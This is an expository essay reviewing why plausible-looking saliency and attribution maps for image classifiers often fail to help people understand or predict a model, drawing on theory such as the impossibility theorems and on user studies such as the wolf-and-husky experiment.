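# Why plausible-looking attribution maps fail to give users insight into a model

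## What attribution maps are and what users are meant to learn from them

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that scores each part of one input for its importance to a neural network's output. It is usually a colour overlay on a photograph or medical scan, with the strongest colours on the highest-scoring parts. Such maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their implicit promise that people who see which parts of an input a model relies on will come to understand how it makes decisions. User studies have often found instead that people who see a sensible map predict the model's behaviour no better than people who never saw one, or miss a flaw that the map was supposed to expose.

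### How a photograph becomes a heatmap

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a typical design, the convolutional network, which passes the picture through a stack of layers. Most of the layers slide small filters across the output of the layer below and record where each filter responds, producing grids called feature maps. The final layer turns scores into probabilities. The network learns its filters from pictures that people have already labeled. As it labels these pictures itself, a loss function measures its error, and backpropagation calculates how each filter should change to reduce that error. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The trained network is a huge collection of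 numbers from which a person can't read any rule for classifying pictures.

The simplest map is the plain gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed for networks of this kind. They begin with an easier case. Suppose the score for "dog" were just a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of the weight on a pixel would then tell you how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one particular picture $I_0$ it behaves roughly like one:

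$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ holds, for every colour value of every pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly. To get these rates, the software runs the picture forward through the network, then runs backpropagation once from the chosen score to compute the effect of the pixels, leaving the filters unchanged. Each pixel then has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest, ignoring plus and minus signs. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore move the score a lot, up or down.

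Raw gradient maps look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply between pictures that a person cannot tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the resulting maps. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to features such as object parts. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. The result is a coarse heatmap for one chosen class, with 14 by 14 cells in some networks. Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the top label changed to "tennis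 ball".

### The wolf and husky demonstration

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, made the best-known early case for showing attribution maps to people. LIME cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and displays the patches with the largest weights.

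Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right; the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

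| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result was encouraging in 2016, and there were others like it. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that their visualisations helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions. Colin and colleagues later turned the wolf and husky task into an experiment on predicting a model's answers.

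The demonstration is weak evidence that maps give people insight in general. Ribeiro and colleagues noted the small sample. No comparison group looked at the ten pictures twice without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. Nearly half of the students had spotted the snow unaided, helped by two mistakes that both suggested it, and all of them had been trained to know what a spurious correlation is. Snow also lies in a different part of the picture from the animal, so a highlight on the background makes the rule obvious.

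### Correctness, plausibility and insight

The literature has often confused the different ways in which a map can be good. Correctness, often called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately a map reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would expect to matter, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people cannot judge correctness by looking, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, give a medical example. A heatmap may closely match a lesion even though altering that region hardly changes the prediction, and a correct map may look wrong to a clinician because the model relies on something other than the disease.

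Developers have relied on plausibility anyway, partly because they have no correct answers to check the maps against. Datasets may include boxes drawn around the object, but, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, no annotation exists for the evidence a model relied on. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth and compared methods by eye, partly on whether the highlights stayed on the object.

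User insight shows in what a person can do, and a map can be correct and plausible without producing any. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM map for the label "tiger cat" covers the cat, which is plausible. Suppose it is also entirely correct, and the network did use those pixels. A viewer still cannot tell whether the network relied on the stripes, the pointed ears or the colour of the fur, and so has little idea what it would do with a plain grey cat. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed this problem to the heatmap's low resolution. They multiplied the heatmap by the output of a finer-grained method, Guided Backpropagation, and the combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted stripes, ears and eyes.

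Researchers measure insight in several ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answers on new inputs. Baer and colleagues, for instance, gave participants 20 practice trials with the model's answer revealed afterwards, then 20 test trials without it. Other studies ask people to find a flaw, typically a spurious signal. This is an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Others have people accept or reject the model's answers, to see whether a map helps them catch errors. Some ask people to describe the model's rule in words, as the wolf and husky study did.

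A user can have one of these abilities without the others. Some participants in the study by Baer and colleagues predicted the model accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Catching errors is an especially weak sign of understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would catch more errors with it, because the more sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides.

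Ratings of satisfaction or felt understanding do not count as insight, because a person can feel informed and still be unable to do anything new. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Outside the laboratory, users cannot check whether an explanation is fully correct, so they cannot know when their confidence is justified.

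### Four proposed reasons, and a rival

An attribution map marks locations in an image, but people often also need to know which property at a location the model responded to. Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned an extreme case, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of patches can explain because the tone is everywhere. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, likewise concluded that maps carry too little information about how classes relate or what a change to the image does. If this missing information is the problem, people should fail even with perfectly correct maps whenever the rules the model might be using concern the same pixels, and succeed when the rules concern different places, such as the snow and the wolf. Concept-based explanations, which name or illustrate a property such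 as stripes, should then help where maps do not.

Users may also not know which flaw to look for. A highlighted corner on an X-ray means little to someone who doesn't know that hospitals put tags there, and a model can go wrong in more ways than anyone can keep in mind while looking through heatmaps. If this explanation is right, people told about a suspect signal in advance should be able to confirm it with a map, while people who weren't told should miss it even when the map highlights it. Researchers can test this prediction by planting flaws in models.

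A sensible-looking map may also stop users from investigating further. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's output for a picture of an acoustic guitar that a network had classified as electric. The highlighted patches included the fretboard, and they wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even though the top answer is wrong, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably. They meant this as a merit, but it is a hazard for someone who has to decide whether to accept the answer. If people read plausibility as confirmation, maps should make them accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, especially when the highlight covers the object itself.

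The remaining proposal is that users have trouble getting from individual maps to an understanding of the whole model. A map is a local explanation, which covers one output, but deciding whether to deploy a model requires a global explanation of how it behaves across inputs. Shortcuts can be rare. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cites a well-known image collection in which about 20% of the horse pictures carried a watermark, and adds that even a shortcut the model uses consistently may not appear in every map. Users therefore have to remember many maps and notice what recurs. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a procedure for selecting a small, varied set of examples. With text classifiers, these examples helped crowd workers choose the better of two models more often than random examples did, but the equivalent for images was left to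 future work. If the main difficulty is combining maps, selecting and summarizing them should help, but making each map more accurate should not.

The discussion so far assumes that the map is correct. A rival explanation is that many maps are wrong, so users fail because they are studying false information. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) strengthened the case for this explanation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using two randomisation tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A method that reveals what a network has learned should give clearly different maps in both tests. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM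 maps did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same as the weights were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that was supposed to explain the tiger cat, produced output resembling that of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, and failing them is less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the tests. Researchers still run them, though *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one common measure of similarity between maps because later work showed that this measure can stay misleadingly high after randomisation.

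*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for the rival view. The study trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without watermarks. The watermark helped predict the label only in the first version. Networks trained on that version relied on it, and their score on a standard accuracy measure (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. But across five attribution methods, the watermark's role in training explained at most 3% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave its area, while its presence in the test picture explained over 45%. A plain edge filter gave similar results.

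The five methods did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, so the result does not cover the two that did best in 2018. Networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on pictures that had one, so the mark did affect their output. Some of the highlighting may therefore be strictly correct but still useless to someone who wants to know what the network learned.

There is also no neutral way to measure how correct a map is. The usual test removes the highest-scoring parts of the picture and measures how fast the model's confidence drops, but the result depends on how those parts are removed. Poolpol and colleagues ran this test on a breast-MRI classifier. When they blacked out the patches, the best method scored 0.346 and a random map scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they blocked the network's internal access to the same patches, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512.

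Experiments can test the rival account without settling that dispute. If incorrect maps are the only problem, people should do well as soon as they receive maps that are correct by construction. The other four accounts predict that much of the difficulty would remain.

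## What a map leaves out even when it is correct

A network can produce nearly the same map for two unrelated labels. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a Siberian husky beside two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the highlighted area explains the flute label as well as it explains the husky label. Rudin argues that a map shows where a network finds relevant information but not how it uses that information. Rudin also objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers then don't find out that the wrong labels have the same one.

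Two maps can also look alike because the method is faulty, so the example does not prove that correct maps leave something out. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, and Adebayo and colleagues used randomisation tests to show that some methods do this almost regardless of the network's weights. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a model so simple that nobody can dispute what the correct map is.

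### Two models with the same map

Imagine a picture with only two pixels. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their brightness, measured from mid-grey, so that 1 is white, 0 is mid-grey and −1 is black. Two models classify the picture, and a positive output means class A:

$$f(x) = 2x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1^2$$

Model $f$ responds to brightness in the first pixel. Model $g$ responds when that pixel is lighter or darker than mid-grey. Neither model uses the second pixel.

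The gradient of $f$ is $(2, 0)$ everywhere. The gradient of $g$ is $(2x_1, 0)$, which is also $(2, 0)$ when the first pixel is white ($x_1 = 1$). For a picture like that, both maps correctly put all the weight on the first pixel. But if that pixel turns black, $f$ gives −2 and $g$ gives 1, so the models disagree about the class.

More elaborate methods do no better. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture, here plain mid-grey, to the actual picture, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For the first pixel, this gives

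$$\text{for } f:\ (1-0)\int_0^1 2\,d\alpha = 2, \qquad \text{for } g:\ (1-0)\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.$$

| | $f = 2x_1$ | $g = x_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $x_1 = 1$ | 2 (class A) | 1 (class A) |
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Any of these, scaled so that the top score is 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output at $x_1 = -1$ | −2 (not class A) | 1 (class A) |

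Integrated gradients does give two different numbers, but they only repeat the difference between the outputs, and they become equal once the software scales the scores to fit a colour range. With a slightly more complicated model, the numbers are equal even before scaling. At $x_1 = 1$, the function $h(x) = x_1 + 2x_1^2 - x_1^3$ has the same output, gradient and integrated gradients as $f$, but at $x_1 = -1$ it gives 2 where $f$ gives −2.

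The map is still useful here because it rules out every model that relies on the second pixel, which is informative to someone who had suspected that pixel. But further maps of $f$ and $g$ add nothing, because a scaled gradient map that ignores plus and minus signs is $(1, 0)$ for both at every brightness of the first pixel except mid-grey. A person who saw a white example and a black one, each with the model's answer, could tell $f$ from $g$ by the answers alone, without seeing any maps.

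According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for different bird species usually highlight the head or upper body, so they look almost identical. As with the tiger cat, the viewer can only guess which property of the highlighted area the network relied on.

How much a map reveals also depends on what the viewer already knows about the model. Someone who knows that the model is a plain weighted sum can work out all of $f$ from the output and the gradient, because $g$ and $h$ are no longer candidates. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. Start with all the models a user considers possible, keep those that give the observed output, and then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative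 if the last step can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. The proof is to start with a function that has any predictions you like on the sample, and bend it in a tiny region around the explained input until it has the required gradient there, leaving the other predictions unchanged. Gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast they can change between inputs, because the gradient at one point then constrains the model nearby.

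The proofs cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave image classifiers to future work. The proofs also use a strict standard, under which a user can rule out only models that contradict the explanation. A trained network may well not bend in the way this standard allows, so the result does not make gradient maps worthless. But anyone who uses a gradient to predict the model's output on other inputs is assuming that the model is fairly smooth, and the map gives no evidence for that.

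### Properties without a location

Some properties belong to the whole picture rather than to a particular part of it, as the missing properties in the examples so far do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists colour, contrast and image quality among the things that can influence a classification but that a map does not usually highlight, because they can't be tied to individual pixels. Blur is another, and researchers have trained models to rely on it as a test case.

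A little arithmetic shows what happens to them on a map. Suppose a model responds to the average brightness of a picture with $n$ pixels. Every pixel then has the same gradient, $1/n$, and the map is a flat wash of colour. Suppose instead that the model responds to contrast, measured as the variance of the brightness values. The gradient for pixel $i$ is then

$$\frac{2}{n}(x_i - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness. The pixels furthest from the average get the highest scores. On a photograph of a small white dog on a dark lawn, the map will highlight the dog. It is entirely correct, since changing those pixels does change the contrast most. Yet nearly everyone who sees it will conclude that the model recognised the dog, and a flat map would at least have looked odd. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* raises a related worry, that maps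 may lead people to give less weight to important attributes that have no highlight.

An attribution map has no natural place to show that something is missing from a picture. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes networks trained on pairs of similar species with the labels reassigned at random. Only one of the two classes then received a manipulation, such as a watermark. Because nothing else predicted the label, a network could correctly identify the unmarked class only by relying on the absence of a mark. Maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. People who look at the map for an unmarked picture will see some other part of the picture highlighted and may take that part for the reason behind the network's answer.

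### A highlighted feature may not be evidence for the label

Even when the evidence has a location and the map finds it, the viewer can misread its role. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressor variables, which are features that improve a model's predictions without themselves carrying any information about the label. In the paper's simplest example, the first feature is the label minus a nuisance, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and the second feature is the nuisance alone. The best linear model adds the two, which leaves exactly $Y$. If the label is 1 and the nuisance is 3, the features are −2 and 3, which sum to 1.

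Gradients give the two features equal weight. This correctly describes the formula, but $X_2$ is statistically unrelated to the answer, and the model uses it only to cancel the nuisance in $X_1$. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could play the same role in photographs. A network might use the brightness of the sky to correct the colour of an animal's coat. A user who sees the sky highlighted will probably suspect a shortcut like the snow behind the wolves, even though the correction is sensible. A real shortcut can produce the same highlight, so a user could also mistake a shortcut for a sensible correction.

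They treat this as a defect in the methods, and for their purposes it is, because they want highlights to indicate features associated with the true label. The same map is fine for someone who only wants to know which pixels the output depends on.

### Which question the map answers

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies questions by whether they are pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class, such as huskies, or a group of classes, such as dogs. Most maps don't indicate which question they answer. Elisha and colleagues point out that the texture of the fur, if highlighted, might be a good reason for choosing husky over shih-tzu but irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

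An explanation of why a network gives "husky" a high score can differ completely from an explanation of why it scores "husky" above "shih-tzu". Suppose that $x_1$ measures how dog-like the head is and $x_2$ measures a husky's fur pattern, and that the network scores "husky" as $3x_1 + x_2$ and "shih-tzu" as $3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient map for "husky" gives the head three times the weight of the fur. The gradient of the difference between the two scores is $(0, 2)$, so only the fur separates the breeds. A user who relies on the "husky" map to explain how the network tells the breeds apart will think that it does so by their heads.

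This gap is easier to close than the others. Contrastive versions of Grad-CAM and other methods already exist, and a caption could state the question. Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods and found that, by their measures, the maps were better at explaining groups of classes than at separating a class from its close relatives. Those measures track how the network's probabilities change when software masks the highlighted pixels, so they don't show whether people do better once they know the question. A contrastive map also doesn't always add information. If the gradients for "husky" and "flute" are proportional to each other, their difference is proportional to both, so all three maps look the same after scaling.

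### Why a map cannot reveal errors by itself

Someone who has to accept or reject a model's answer wants to know whether it is right, and understanding how the model behaves is not enough to tell them. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates three things that a person might understand: the task boundary, which is the true division of inputs into labels; the model boundary, which is the division the model makes; and model error, which is the set of inputs on which the two disagree. Forward simulation tests whether people understand the model boundary, but to catch errors they have to compare it with the task boundary.

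Their argument uses a causal diagram, but the idea is simple. An attribution method takes the model and the input and computes a map from them. It has no access to the true label. Once the model and the input are fixed, the map is fixed too, and it would be exactly the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems from this:

- If people don't see the model's answer, an explanation can help them predict it.
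- If they do see the answer, an explanation computed from the model alone can't improve their grasp of the true label or of the model's errors, unless they bring some intuition about the task.

In one thought experiment, an alien who knows no human language has to sort texts by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category. The alien still can't tell whether the connection makes sense, so it can only accept the model's answer.

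The theorem assumes that the model's answer is the best one its information allows. Otherwise a map could flag errors by itself, for example by looking scattered when the model is likely to be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, would break this assumption, because the model could use the same signal to correct its answers. Real networks may well contain unused signals like this, so the theorem may not apply to them. It also only sets an upper limit on what an ideally rational user could gain.

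People can use their intuitions to overcome the obstacle in two ways. They can judge relevance, meaning whether the model used the right sort of information. Someone who sees "Chicago" highlighted as a sign that a hotel review is fake may doubt that a city's name has anything to do with deception. They can also judge mechanism, meaning whether the model connects the information to the label in a valid way. Someone who knows that more education goes with less reoffending might distrust a model that predicts the opposite. These intuitions can be wrong. In the hotel review dataset, "Chicago" did help to identify fakes, partly because people who invent a hotel stay rarely mention specific streets or neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues also found in an experiment that people who could not use their intuitions agreed with the model more often.

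An attribution map can help a person judge whether a model relied on something relevant, but not whether the model used it sensibly. If the map highlights snow, a person can object that snow is irrelevant to the species. If it highlights a lesion, a radiologist can confirm that the lesion is relevant, but the map doesn't show whether the network used its border, density or size in a medically sensible way.

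### The impossibility theorems

The best-known formal results on the limits of attribution come from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). The paper examines whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model's output would change if one feature varied within some range around its current value. For example, a user might want to know whether the model responds to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray or ignores them.

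The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which may be one blank picture or a whole dataset. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that scores a feature by its average effect when it is added to different subsets of the other features.

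The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range that the user is asking about, which holds if the baseline is a black picture or contains one training example from further away. And the user must be unable to rule out models that behave in the specified way inside the range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The conclusion is then

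$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is how often the user flags a model that responds to the watermark, and specificity is how often the user clears a model that ignores it, each measured on the model where the user does worst. A user who flags every responsive model at least 80% of the time will therefore clear some unresponsive model at most 20% of the time, which is no better than flagging models at random with 80% probability.

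In the single-feature case of the proof, completeness sets the feature's score to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline. We can pair a model whose output rises around the feature's current value with a second model that has the same output at that value but falls around it. We can then adjust the second model's outputs far from that value until its average matches the first model's. Both models get the same score, although a small increase in the feature raises one output and lowers the other. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features. There are infinitely many such pairs, so the problem is not limited to one contrived example.

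The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the right answer about sufficiently small changes to a feature, where SHAP and integrated gradients can fail. But greying out a watermark is not a small change, and the gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested a very simple family, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the output 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, every method they tried, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, came close to random guessing. But they treated single pixels as the features and sampled ten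 at a time, whereas people read maps in patches. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a large highlight on a hospital tag would mislead anyone.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different kind of impossibility result, for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for methods that score whole groups of features, which suggests that part of the problem comes from scoring features one at a time.

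Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the ten pixels of a watermark shifts the output by more than 1%. The test would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. It requires a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, and someone must first think to test the watermark.

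### When location is enough

Maps can still be useful, as the example of wolves in snow shows. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues found that maps also helped people predict the answers of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, concludes that maps can help people understand a model's mistakes if the causes are specific to a location, but are of little use alone when knowing which region mattered doesn't reveal what about it mattered.

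The definition by Günther and colleagues explains why. A single map can settle whether the model relies on the animal or the background, because the two possibilities produce different maps, but even many maps may not settle whether it relies on ear shape or fur colour, because those produce much the same map. A map's usefulness therefore depends on how well it addresses what the user was unsure about. The wolf case also makes maps look slightly more useful than they are. Snow was not quite the whole rule, so a student who identified it might still have been surprised by the classifier's answer for a husky on pale sand.

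Of the four proposed reasons why maps fail, theory clearly supports only the first, that a map shows which parts of the input the model relies on but not what it uses there. The two-pixel models show this with maps that are indisputably correct. The impossibility theorems support it less clearly. A SHAP score of zero for a watermark that the model responds to may be calculated correctly, but if a correct map must reflect what drove the output, the map is wrong. The theorem then supports the rival explanation, that maps fail because they are incorrect, at least as strongly.

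Chen and colleagues' theorem gives some indirect support to the idea that users don't know which flaw to look for, because it makes a user's knowledge of the task indispensable. But it doesn't establish how much knowledge real users have, and no theorem can show that people take a sensible-looking map as confirmation. Rudin's husky example gives them a good reason not to, but finding out whether they do would take psychological research.

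Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each one by changing only in a tiny region, without constraining its behavior elsewhere. If something similar holds for images, even a perfect summary of fifty heatmaps would not guarantee that users understand the whole model, and their failure to understand it may not be due to poor memory or attention.

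## Experiments in which people predict a model's answers

The two-pixel models and the theorems show what even an ideal reader couldn't learn from a map, but not whether this missing information is why real people fail to understand a model. Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's answers, comes closest to testing this, since someone who understands a model's rule should be able to apply it to a new picture. However, people can also predict correctly without understanding the model at all, and studies differ a lot in how well they prevent this.

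### What a sound test must exclude

An explanation can reveal the answer that people are supposed to predict. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME displays a predicted probability, so anyone who sees its explanation of a test item can more or less read off the model's answer. Heatmaps can also reveal the answer. In an example from Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, a network has labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", and its map highlights the weathervane more than the building. Someone choosing between the two labels can guess the network's answer from this map without knowing what it would do with another barn. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing explanations only for practice examples, then testing people on new inputs without explanations.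 Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for practice and testing.

People can also do well by labelling the pictures themselves, because a good model usually gives the true label. Yang and colleagues asked 76 people, who saw no explanations, which of two labels an image network had chosen for each picture. They correctly predicted 85.3% of the network's right answers but only 32.5% of its errors, so they mostly assumed that it would see what they saw. The network was wrong on two thirds of these pictures, and the overall score was 49.8%. If it had been right on nine pictures out of ten, the same people would have scored about

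$$0.9 \times 85.3\% + 0.1 \times 32.5\% \approx 80\%$$

without knowing anything more about it.

Researchers often choose test items so that the model is right on exactly half of them, which means someone who just gives the true labels scores 50%. But people can still score higher without understanding the model if they make the same mistakes it does. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to predict the answers of text classifiers. Given only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several balanced datasets. Even if they predicted every correct answer, they must also have predicted more than 40% of the classifier's errors. Poché and colleagues also tried replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", but then an "explanation" that revealed only which class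 each label stood for beat all the real explanation methods.

A test therefore has to measure how well people predict after studying the same examples without explanations. Hase and Bansal add that people should have to answer every item, since otherwise a method that explains only a few cases will look better than it is. In their study of text and tabular models, 32 students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, and clearly improved in very few cases. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on tabular data but by only 1 point on film reviews. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. Colin and colleagues criticise this design because everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of any improvement, a problem that separate groups avoid.

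Yang and colleagues gave people heatmaps together with example pictures, and overall accuracy at predicting the network's answers rose from 49.8% to 55.0%. People predicted more of the network's errors (44.0%) and slightly fewer of its right answers (78.9%). But the researchers had chosen the examples to lead people to the network's answer on that particular test picture, which also had a heatmap, so some of the gain may have come from the explanations revealing the answer.

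Other studies use the name "forward simulation" for a different task. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) introduced a method that scores whole shapes instead of pixels, and tested it with 43 people. Each trial showed a heatmap beside a picture in which everything was masked except the region the method ranked highest. People answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". Each method revealed the same amount of the picture. People named the object correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods.

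This tests whether the highlighted region is recognisable. The participants never saw how the network behaved on other pictures, and they were asked to name the object, not predict the network's answer. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the grass behind them. People shown a correct map would see a patch of grass and fail to name the dog, while people shown an incorrect map that outlined the dog would name it easily. The test therefore rewards plausible maps whether or not they are correct, and a score of 91.7% is no evidence that people could predict the network's answers.

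### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only pictures that a network had misclassified, so that people could not rely on the true labels. Online workers saw a picture and its correct label, were told that an algorithm had mistaken it for something else, and tried to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. The other four options were random labels from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some workers also saw five maps of the picture, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

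Attribution maps made people worse at predicting the model's answers. In one experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them. In a second, stricter experiment, where both groups saw the same pictures and no worker could be in both groups, accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them. The maps were for the test pictures themselves, so any information they leaked about the answers should have raised accuracy.

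The high scores without maps suggest that people mostly judged by resemblance. A network that mislabels an object often picks something that looks like it, while four random alternatives usually look different. The maps may have distracted people from this easy strategy without reducing their understanding of the network. With maps, accuracy fell sharply when the network had confused two similar-looking things, from 84% to 66% in the second experiment.

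Accuracy also fell, from 59% to 41%, when the network seemed to have relied on the background, for example by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. This is some evidence against the theory that maps fail because they show only where the evidence is, since showing the location should reveal a background error, as it did with the wolves in snow. But only 18 of the pictures in the second experiment involved this kind of error, and Shen and Huang had sorted the errors by eye.

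### Cats and horses

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, describes a study in which 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would report a cat, or in other trials a horse, in each of 14 pictures. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence. Beside each test picture were 12 similar-looking examples with the network's answers: six where it had correctly found the animal, three where it had missed one, and three where it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw maps of the examples, but none saw maps of the test pictures. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and passes shares of it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Separately, half of the participants saw the network's numerical scores for the examples.

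People who saw attribution maps predicted 60.7% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer over 14 pictures. The numerical scores made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither maps nor scores made people more confident.

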